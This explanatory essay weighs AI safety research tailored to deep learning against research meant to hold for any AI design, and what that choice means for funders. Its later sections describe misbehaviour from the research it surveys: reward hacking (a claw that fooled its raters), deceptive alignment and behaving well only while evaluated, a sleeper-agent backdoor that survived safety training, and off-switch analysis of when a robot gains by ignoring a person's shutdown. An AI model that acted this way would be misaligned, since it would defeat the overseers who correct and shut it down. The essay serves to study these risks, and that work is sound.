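# Should AI safety research be tailored to deep learning or apply to any AI system, and what does the choice mean for funding?

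## Deep learning, other kinds of AI, and the safety research that fits each

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of the field now called Coefficient Giving, defined alignment in a 2021 call for proposals as the problem of building machines that are more capable than their designers and still "robustly try to do what their designers intended". That definition applies to any AI system, however it works inside. Nearly all of today's leading systems use deep learning, and safety researchers can either tailor their work to it or look for results that hold for other designs too. A method for interpreting the inside of a neural network may be useless on a system of another design, while a theorem that covers every possible design may be too general to help with current systems. Researchers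 and their funders have to decide how much of each kind of work to pursue.

Deep learning means building an AI by adjusting the numbers in a neural network, so nobody writes the resulting program by hand. Each layer of the network takes in numbers (the pixels of a picture, say), multiplies them by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains the training step, gradient descent. For every weight at once, the computer calculates whether a small nudge up or down would improve the score on some examples, applies all the nudges, and repeats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, all general-purpose AI models are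 built with deep learning, and most of the best ones use a single network design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input.

For most of AI's history, the leading systems worked very differently from deep learning. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes symbolic AI, which manipulates written facts and rules by logic, as one of the two main approaches to the field and the dominant one in the second half of the twentieth century. One symbolic design is the logical planner. People give it a description of the world, a list of actions and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Another is the expert system, which LIMSWiki's *Expert system* divides into a knowledge base of if–then rules and an "inference engine" that applies the rules to the facts of a case. In the 1980s many people thought expert systems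 were the future of AI, which is a reason to be cautious about similar predictions for newer designs.

Probabilistic programs and evolutionary search are two other alternatives that don't fit neatly under logic. In a probabilistic program, the programmer describes how the data could have arisen, including the role of chance (a patient has flu with some probability, and flu causes fever with some other probability), and a general procedure infers the likely cause of the fever. The computer may learn the probabilities from data, but a person chose what each of them means. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them at random, drops the poor performers and repeats. Cotra describes a close relative, local search by random tweaks, and explains why it does worse than gradient descent at scale: with billions of numbers to set, trying enough tweaks would take too much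 computation. Like deep learning, evolutionary search can produce programs that no one wrote and no one understands, so an AI isn't necessarily easy to understand just because it doesn't use deep learning.

Hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic, combine neural networks with explicit search, logic or probabilistic models. The usual example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) combined networks that evaluate positions and networks that select moves with a search through possible continuations, and the program beat the European champion 5–0. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaGo represents the state of the game and the rules explicitly, so it cannot play an illegal move, but its reasons for preferring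 one legal move to another are hidden in the network. The paper also treats language models that call outside programs, such as a Python interpreter, as neurosymbolic, and by that definition many current products are already hybrids. For safety, the label matters less than which part of the system makes the choices, and in both AlphaGo and these language models that is largely the opaque neural network.

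### One robot, two ways to choose a route

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), describes a robot called Rob that carries coffee around an office. Rob has six actions and can be in four places (a coffee shop, a mail room, a laboratory and the office of someone named Sam). Five features describe any situation: Rob's location, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail. There are therefore 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. Each action has a written precondition and a written effect. For example, Rob can pick up coffee only if he is at the coffee shop and not already holding any, and the effect is that he has coffee.

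The goal is also a written line, such as "Sam does not want coffee". If Rob starts in the laboratory with empty hands, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where that line is true. In the shortest sequence, which has five steps, Rob moves twice to reach the coffee shop, picks up the coffee, moves once to Sam's office, and delivers it.

Somebody typed the goal into the file, where an engineer can read and change it. The engineer can also check any plan before Rob sets off. Poole and Mackworth call a condition that has to hold in every state along the way a "maintenance goal", and they note that these are often safety goals. Because there are only 64 states, a computer can go through all of them and rule out every plan that takes coffee into the laboratory.

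That guarantee covers only the model of the office, which may be wrong. In the model, Rob cannot drop the coffee, nobody can steal it, and delivering it always ends Sam's wish for coffee. Realistic problems also have far too many states to list. If someone enters the wrong goal, the planner will reach that goal instead of the intended one.

If we replace the planner with a neural network that takes in a picture of the floor and outputs a move, and train it by rewarding deliveries, there is no longer a line of code that states the goal. The reward rule is written down, but it specifies what the trainers scored, and the network may have learned some other habit that scored just as well. For example, if Sam sat in the north-east corner all through training, "go to Sam" and "go to the north-east corner" would earn exactly the same reward, so we couldn't tell from the training record which one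 the network had learned.

Something very similar has happened in a simpler setting. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner area. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, predictions based on three measures of distance were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The behaviour depended on the layout, so neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes it well.

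About halfway through the network, the computation passes through 128 grids of numbers called channels, and each number is an activation. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese. To test them, they replaced the values in those channels with ones the network had computed for a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to draw the network towards the matching spot in the maze. But moving the cheese itself still steered it better than any edit did, so the network must have contained other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers had not found.

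The researchers located parts of something like a goal and showed that those parts affect behaviour, but they could not show that they had found all of it. That is a real result, but a much weaker one than reading the goal from a line in a file. Chiatti and colleagues similarly say that safety requirements in general are notoriously hard to check in deep networks, and that the available guarantees often rest on simplifying assumptions or a great deal of computation.

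A real delivery robot would probably need both kinds of inspection. According to *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), most robots and autonomous vehicles are hybrids in which neural modules sit inside a symbolic system.

### Tailored research, general research, and research that serves both

Safety research is tailored when its methods or results depend on the system being a neural network. The search for cheese channels is tailored because Rob's planner has no channels. Tailored research often focuses on what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI built with known techniques and no new insight into intelligence. General research aims for results that hold however the system is built. The best-known example is agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed systems, which people associate with the Machine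 Intelligence Research Institute.

A project can also serve both deep learning and other kinds of AI, if its results apply to both and are relevant to problems in each. A theorem about ideal reasoners with unlimited computing time might apply to every system in principle and still not help anyone fix an actual planner or network. A way to work out a robot's goal from the outside would help the owner of either robot, although the planner's owner could also read the goal in the planner's file.

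In practice, safety research can be more or less tailored to deep learning. One can judge how tailored a project is by asking which assumptions about the system it relies on, and how much of the work would still be useful if they were false. Four assumptions cover most of the range, each less specific than the last about how the system is built.

The narrowest assumption is that the system is a transformer that reasons in text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square one move at a time. They applied probes, small models trained to recover a given fact from the network's activations, before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. Before the reasoning, the activations carried a rough map and a longer plan, but afterwards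 they were mostly about the next move. This comparison is only possible if the system writes out its reasoning.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) notes that most probing studies of this kind examine how models represent the world or their own future behaviour, and that researchers understand much less about whether language-model agents weigh the later value of their available actions.

The other half of Arghal and colleagues' paper uses tests that would work on any program that can move through a grid, whatever its design. They compared the model's moves with the best possible route, and in one test they left a useless key in the grid. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

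A broader assumption is that the system is a network trained by gradient descent. The maze study is an example. Its network processes pictures, not text, and the researchers' edits required only access to the activations. Strictly, the edits don't require gradient descent, since researchers could also overwrite the activations of a network whose weights were set by evolutionary search.

Some research, such as the moved-cheese test, makes the still broader assumption that the system learns. In that test, Langosco and colleagues found what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in new surroundings but uses it to pursue an unintended goal. Researchers can test for this by leaving a coincidence in the training examples, breaking it afterwards and watching what the system does. Langosco and colleagues used a neural network, but any system that learns its behaviour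 from examples could fail in the same way. Rob's planner could not, because it never had training examples. It pursues the goal that was typed in, including any mistakes in it.

The last assumption is only that the system pursues goals. Arghal and colleagues describe a measure by MacDermott and colleagues (2024) that scores how goal-directed a system is by how much it helps, when predicting the system's behaviour, to assume that it has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The measure can apply to both the planner and the network because it looks only at behaviour, but this is also its weakness. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who argue that behavioural measures falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, and Bellot and colleagues (2025), who prove that there are strict limits on what an observer can infer about goals from behaviour when the system's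 internal picture of the world differs from the real world. Even with a good score, an engineer would learn only that the robot is after the coffee, and would still not know which activation to change.

These assumptions don't nest perfectly, since the planner pursues a goal without learning anything and a spam filter learns but hardly pursues a goal. Their order is still a fair guide to how much of a project would be lost if AI designs changed.

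Whether research is tailored to deep learning is a separate question from whether it is theoretical or experimental. A mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, for example, would be pure theory but entirely tailored. Cotra mentions a theorem on which such a theory might build, which says that a large enough neural network with the right weights can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find those weights. A theory that did would help greatly with neural networks but wouldn't help with Rob's planner.

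Experiments can also be general. Researchers could run the moved-cheese test on a neural network, an evolved controller and a system that learns explicit rules. If all three headed for the empty corner, that would be evidence about learning in general. If only the neural network did, the problem would more likely be specific to neural networks. A funder who wants general results can therefore fund experiments as well as mathematics, and a funder who cares only about deep learning may still want some theorems.

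In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for comments on its draft call for alignment projects working with deep learning systems, and one reader asked whether it might later invite safety research that "applies equally well to DL and non-DL systems". The wording of such a call affects who applies and how reviewers judge applications, and the sums are large for a small field. Open Philanthropy recommended about $16.6 million in grants under the 2021 call, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months across 21 research areas, some of them specific to language models.

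## The case for tailoring research to deep learning

According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), experiments and ideas that draw on them have come to dominate alignment research. Researchers do much of this work on large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, because these are the most generally capable models and developers are building AI agents on top of them. Studying them helps in the long run only if the dangerous systems of the future resemble today's, or if the lessons carry over to systems that don't.

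Paul Christiano made the classic argument for this bet in 2016. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that known techniques would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. He didn't claim that such "prosaic AI" was the likely outcome. But he argued that if AGI were built this way, nobody would know how to align it, and people wouldn't necessarily learn how by building it.

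His example was an automated company that learns to maximise its profit by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. While such companies are weak, shareholders collect the profits and the law restrains the companies. More capable ones could manipulate people and influence governments, and their owners would have no ready way to make them pursue anything harder to measure than profit. Even if everyone agreed to restrict these systems, anyone who skimped on the restrictions would gain an advantage. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a reward shapes what a system learns without necessarily becoming its goal (the maze network that sometimes headed for the empty corner is an example). Christiano agreed, but replied that nobody knows how to choose rewards that produce the behaviour people want.

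In his view, waiting would gain little. A programmer in 2016 could already sketch a reinforcement learner that might become superhuman with enough computing power and some fiddling. Nobody could sketch working code for any of the alignment proposals, because they were missing ideas that researchers wouldn't get from learning which network design had won. He thought having the finished system might make alignment research several times more efficient, but it wouldn't take researchers from no idea to a solution.

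Christiano also put an upper limit on the value of waiting. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some detail that nobody knows yet, and the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers who work on that possibility will be right with probability p, so knowing the answer in advance would multiply their expected useful work by at most 1/p. If p is 25%, the gain is at most fourfold. This is only an average, and those researchers would have a 75% chance of producing nothing useful. Christiano meant the formula for details within prosaic AI, such as the large-scale design of the network, where there are few options. If we apply it to whether AI will be prosaic at all, using his own minimum of 10%, the limit rises to tenfold, which is no longer small.

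So the argument needs a reason to expect the work to be useful even if new ideas arrive. Christiano argued that whatever AGI people build will probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one, and have the problems those techniques cause. He added that alignment work matters more if powerful AI comes soon, perhaps ten times more if it comes within 15 years, and that such AI is more likely to be prosaic. The factor of ten was a guess based on simple heuristics about diminishing returns.

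Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible approach. If the problem is infeasible, that is also worth finding out early, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems, and they are unlikely to try without strong evidence. But people learn from a failed research programme only if they can tell why it failed.

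Later developments partly support the claim about shared techniques. Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, whereas developers now train a network on huge amounts of text first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. Yet reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he and his colleagues published in 2017, carried over to the new systems. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call it the cornerstone of aligning the leading models of the time. The method survived a large change in training, but the new systems are still neural networks, so its success is weak evidence about whether it would survive a move away from deep learning.

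### Is deep learning only a fashion?

In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, suggested in a talk that the popularity of deep learning might unduly influence alignment researchers. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked why the influence was "undue". He argued that someone with no other information should pay a lot of attention to the most successful paradigm. Xuan accepted this but thought we do have other information.

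AI researchers tend to follow trends. They were excited about expert systems in the 1980s, about a family of flexible Bayesian models around 2010, and then about deep learning. Shah agreed that this habit makes deep learning less promising than it would otherwise look. But with a hundred other plausible directions, it can still be the best single bet, because anyone who leaves it has to guess which of the hundred comes next. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that the next big thing would be something that already had published papers, and that before 2023 many approaches would be claimed as the next big thing and fail. This is a good argument against moving safety researchers to one particular rival of deep learning, but not against seeking results that hold for any system, because that work doesn't require a guess about the next paradigm.

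Xuan also described an informal debate at the 2019 meeting of AAAI, a large academic AI conference. Most of the audience voted against the AI community continuing to focus mostly on machine learning. Yet most of the conference's papers were about machine learning, and someone suggested, to some laughter, that people wrote them because they would get published. Shah replied that AI research may need more variety even if alignment research doesn't. He argued that there are enough AI researchers to explore different approaches, while the few alignment researchers should follow the dominant paradigm and be ready to switch. He is right that the vote doesn't settle the question for alignment, since it was about a much larger field.

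His own case for concentrating depends on how small the alignment field is. He argued that a field of five researchers almost certainly shouldn't diversify and a field of a million definitely should. That is hard to dispute, but the actual number is somewhere in between, and he didn't say how large the field must be before it should diversify. He judged in 2020 that it was still too small, and Open Philanthropy's spending plans for 2025 suggest that it has grown since.

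The plan to switch later is more doubtful. It assumes that alignment researchers will notice a new paradigm well before it becomes dangerous, and that people who have spent years on neural networks can quickly start doing useful work on something else. Much of Shah's case depends on these assumptions. Both may be true, but he gave no evidence for either.

Shah found Xuan's appeal to experts the most compelling point, because it identified actual alternatives. The prominent researchers Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Josh Tenenbaum wanted to revive symbolic and Bayesian methods, perhaps in hybrids. Shah replied that all three expect AGI to take a long time, and that work is generally more useful if AGI comes soon. He would also set aside anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, because if they are right, there is no catastrophe for alignment research to prevent. These are sensible points about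 priorities, even if the three experts are right. But he assumes that early work on a distant problem is worth less, which is doubtful for research that takes decades, because it has to start decades before it is needed.

Xuan and Shah both expected hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods to be important. Xuan thought that most recent progress in areas where data are scarce had come from these hybrids, so the safety of pure deep learning mattered less. Shah couldn't see any alignment problem that hybrids would add, and said he would be excited to see research on one if somebody found it. He is probably right about systems like AlphaGo, because the opaque network makes most of the important choices. But his not having seen a new problem is weak evidence about hybrids in general, because the field he was describing mostly studied networks.

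They also disagreed about what networks can learn. Xuan doubted that a network trained by rewards would learn a concept such as promising in a way that holds up in new situations, unless its designers built in some preference for logical structure. Shah answered that a model such as GPT-3 can learn the concept from text, and that the rewards then only encourage certain kinds of output. This is a plausible account of how a network could learn what a promise is, but it doesn't establish whether the network would keep its promises.

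### Google DeepMind's plan

Five years later, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long paper on how the AI company Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm by three ideas: increasing computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and improving algorithms to use them more efficiently. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which Xuan offered as a hybrid. Some of the disagreement about whether deep learning will last is therefore about how to label systems like AlphaGo.

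In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, how much could change before the assumption failed. Albanie said that abandoning transformers wouldn't break it, and that even evolutionary search would fit in some sense. Copying human brains into computers would break it, and so might highly logical systems, similar to expert systems, that didn't use today's kind of learning. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. The paper focuses more narrowly than Albanie's answer suggests, on capabilities that large general-purpose models acquire through gradient descent.

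Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they could be wrong if progress stalls or a new paradigm replaces the current one. They argue against a stall on the grounds that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that all three trends can plausibly continue until about 2030, and that they will probably keep producing progress. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, and they cite Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

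They give three reasons to doubt that the current paradigm will be replaced: it has a large lead in money and expertise, investors have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps improving, and no mature rival comes close. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards something cheaper, and that science has seen many paradigm shifts. The lead in expertise also matters for Shah's advice to switch later. If retraining staff would be slow and costly for AI developers, retraining would probably be slow and costly for safety researchers too, although a slow change among developers would at least give the researchers some warning.

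A bet on deep learning could be wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. If AI progress stalls, much of DeepMind's research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was supposed to prevent. If a new paradigm replaces deep learning, people would face dangerous systems with the wrong tools, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

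They accept that risk because they find it plausible that by 2030 developers will have AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Some safety approaches that might offer general theoretical guarantees may not be ready by then, while rougher, more experimental ones would be available sooner. They prefer what they call "anytime" methods, which a developer could add to its existing systems at short notice. They leave slower foundational work out of the paper, though they grant that it could bring greater benefits. Albanie told Filan that DeepMind still keeps some diversity in its research because the timing is so uncertain.

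This reasoning is strongest for a company that is building the systems, since it may need its safety measures at any moment. A philanthropic funder has no models to release, so it might accept the same forecast and still fund slower work, particularly if the companies are already funding faster work.

DeepMind's methods are also less tied to neural networks than the plan's focus suggests. Its main idea for training is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge whether another AI's output is good, ideally as well as someone with unlimited time who understood all the reasons for the output. This requires a system that learns from judgements, but not necessarily a neural network. Albanie thought that a Bayesian agent would force the company to revisit much of the plan, but he agreed that oversight might fit after Filan suggested it could inform such an agent about a reward it was uncertain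 of. Limits on which tools and data a system can reach would work for almost any design. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network, depends much more on how the system works.

### The alignment problem for pretrained networks

Most earlier writing on the dangers of AGI relied on abstract concepts, often from classical AI, and Ngo and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell whether the arguments apply to modern systems. They therefore assume a particular way of building AGI. In pretraining, a network first learns to predict parts of a huge dataset. People then judge its outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to score well with the reward model. Researchers can ask what might go wrong at each stage and look for early signs in existing networks.

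People can end up rewarding outputs that only look good. In a 2017 experiment, a system being trained to grab a ball with a claw instead learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the people giving the rewards. Ngo and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. A system that knows what its supervisors check could limit its cheating to what they don't check. Earlier researchers had quizzed language models about their own design and training with inconclusive results, but a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly.

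The network could also learn the wrong goal. The paper defines a goal as a set of outcomes that a system consistently favours when it predicts the results of its actions. As a rule of thumb, it says, networks tend to learn goals that correlate with reward throughout training, which may include "convince the supervisor" as well as "tell the truth". Goals can also extend well beyond the training examples. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. It is uncertain how far today's networks have goals in this sense, but the paper's argument requires only that later networks have them to a much greater extent.

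The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment. If a network has a goal its trainers don't want and plans only for the next moment, it acts on the goal, gets a low reward, and gradient descent changes it. If it plans far ahead, it can behave well throughout training, which keeps its goal intact, and pursue the goal after release. To do this, it must be able to tell training from release. In an early test of a related skill, GPT-4 judged with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data. Even without dates, it could use clues such as a person having a different job. Ngo and colleagues note that this isn't the same as recognising release.

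Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes bad behaviour that a model has already learned. They trained language models to behave well until the calendar date changed and badly afterwards, then applied the safety training. The bad behaviour often survived in the largest models. Because the researchers had put it there themselves, the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not whether it would arise on its own.

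The restatement breaks the argument into separate claims about a known training process, so researchers can test each claim and try to fix the step where training goes wrong. It doesn't establish that AGI will be misaligned, and it doesn't make general research unnecessary. To argue that systems with many different goals would seek power, Ngo and colleagues rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) about ideal decision-makers, not neural networks. They also cite, as a precursor of cheating under supervision, a case from evolutionary search in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them and stopped their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation was over.

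### Faster correction from experiments

Because deep learning systems exist, researchers who are wrong about them can find out quickly. They can train a network, see the safety method fail, change it and try again. A mathematician who proves a theorem about ideal agents can check the proof, but needs a real machine to test whether the assumptions fit anything people will build. Being able to test methods this way is probably the best reason for tailored research besides the forecast that deep learning will last. It holds even if the forecast is uncertain, as long as some of the lessons carry over to other kinds of AI.

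DeepMind's plan relies on this kind of correction. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps if computation and research effort grow gradually. Under that assumption, testers can catch a flawed assumption at the next increase in capability, before it does much harm. These increases may still come quickly. Albanie told Filan that if AI begins to speed up AI research, developers will have to repeat their tests at shorter and shorter intervals, hand much of the safety work to AI, and stop if they can't keep up.

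The evidence behind the plan can change quickly, and in one case it already has. Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns new concepts during use, partly because AI was still poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that were easy for people but hard for AI. Later models score very highly on the first version of the puzzles. This removes part of the reason for putting the work off, though one benchmark doesn't show that goal drift has become a danger.

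Experiments are less useful when the system can recognise them. Ngo and colleagues warn that if developers penalise the bad behaviour they catch, the system may behave better or may learn to misbehave more subtly, and it will be hard to tell which. Experimental feedback is therefore least reliable for the deceptive systems that people most need to detect.

Even without deception, good test results may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently in new situations. They want a mathematical theory of how training data shape the inside of a network. They start from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of learning systems that includes neural networks.

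One result of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs possible solutions by how well they explain the data. Ignoring smaller terms, inference prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has an average error 0.01 higher than that of a complex, aligned one, but a λ that is lower by 10. The extra error costs it 0.01 × n, and its simplicity saves it 10 × log n. With natural logarithms, the misaligned solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples, even though the aligned one fits the data better. Gradient descent doesn't always find the solutions that Bayesian inference prefers, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite several experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how real networks develop.

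## The case for research that holds for any AI system

Engineers need to know how to state the goal they want an AI to learn, and when a capable machine would let people correct it. Singular learning theory may one day help them predict what a network will learn, but it wouldn't answer either question. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that questions like these come up for almost any sufficiently advanced AI, so people should try to answer them without assuming a particular design. If that is right, the answers will still be useful after another approach replaces deep learning.

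*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research agenda. The agenda covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct its design. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that researchers could start on immediately and that ordinary AI research would probably leave unsolved. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it. They also looked for problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. For example, people shouldn't rely on a machine that has an incentive to deceive its programmers to help remove that incentive.

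### Problems that remain with unlimited computing power

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) proposed finding such problems by asking what we still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter and some robotic factories, and your only goal was to make as much diamond as possible, by any means. Soares said that nobody knew what program to run, and that extra computing power wouldn't help.

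A contrasting example is a sealed box that displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with the observations so far, give simpler ones more weight, and choose the answers with the highest predicted score. This would work, though it would be hopelessly slow on a real computer. Roughly speaking, researchers know how to solve any reinforcement learning problem this way, using a theoretical design called AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. However, the box has to be indestructible, because the program is designed only to maximize the score. If it could break the box open and fix the score at the maximum, that plan would rank highest.

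The program isn't given a score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the ones bonded to four others. In the brute-force method, each hypothesis produces predictions, but nothing in it is labelled "carbon". And if the program starts with a model made of atoms and later discovers quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that matches its old definition of diamond. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of finding a goal's concepts in a world model "ontology identification".

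This problem doesn't depend on neural networks. Rob the coffee robot avoids it only because people wrote its model of the office and labelled the model's features. A planner that built its own model would face the same problem, as do researchers who search a maze-solving network for the channels that track the cheese.

Soares used the history of chess to explain why researchers might work on a version of the problem whose solution no real computer could run. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by listing every move and reply and working backwards from the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later.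 But its designers used Shannon's ideas, and someone who understood no more than Poe couldn't have begun to design it.

The chess story is good evidence that an idealised solution can guide practical ones, but not that practical success has to wait for theory. Soares and Fallenstein accept that applications have often come first. They claim only that some of the theory should come before the application when mistakes could kill people. Their example is an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, however many were run, because the designers wouldn't have thought to simulate radio. Since this happened with evolutionary search, it also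 supports the claim that such problems aren't specific to neural networks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explained the same reasoning with an analogy. He imagined a world that has rockets but no calculus or theory of gravity. Engineers there plan to point a rocket at the Moon and steer as they go. Meanwhile, a small institute studies how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle a perfectly round Earth with no air. Its researchers don't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but they think that people who can't solve this problem don't understand orbits and so won't reach the Moon.

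An earlier essay on the analogy, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, distinguishes this work from choosing a landing site and from the engineering needed to reach escape velocity safely. It also addresses the common question of what would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus. MIRI worried that people without calculus would be too confused to plan the route, not that a pilot would be unable to add up small numbers quickly enough during the flight.

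The analogy helps explain why someone would study such unrealistic cases, but it isn't evidence that AI is like rocketry. We know in hindsight that a short mathematical theory describes orbits, and there may not be one for intelligence. The analogy also leaves out the reason not to rely on trial and error with AI, which is that the first failure of a superhuman system might be too destructive for anyone to try again.

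### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a more concrete example of general research, studies when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, usually has a reason not to, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take the action it has in mind without giving her the chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

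Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The expected value of acting at once is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4, the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision is free information about what she wants, and such information can't lower the expected value of a well-made choice. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information, and waiting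 would never beat the better of the other two options.

People make mistakes, of course. Let the person err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Then she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, and waiting is worth

8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot that is trying to help her should ignore her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't have an off switch within the toddler's reach.

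Their own model of human error is a little more forgiving. In it, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, and the probability that the person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4, still more than 4. With β = 20, it is worth about 3.9, and the robot does slightly better by acting without her.

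The robot's reason to wait also weakens as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is again the constant error rate. Waiting is now better only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. This is fine if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise the robot will be hardest to stop when it is confidently wrong. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it can't pick out useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from a strong incentive to wait was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

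The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot could learn her wishes another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn them, and then decide. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who see only part of the situation.

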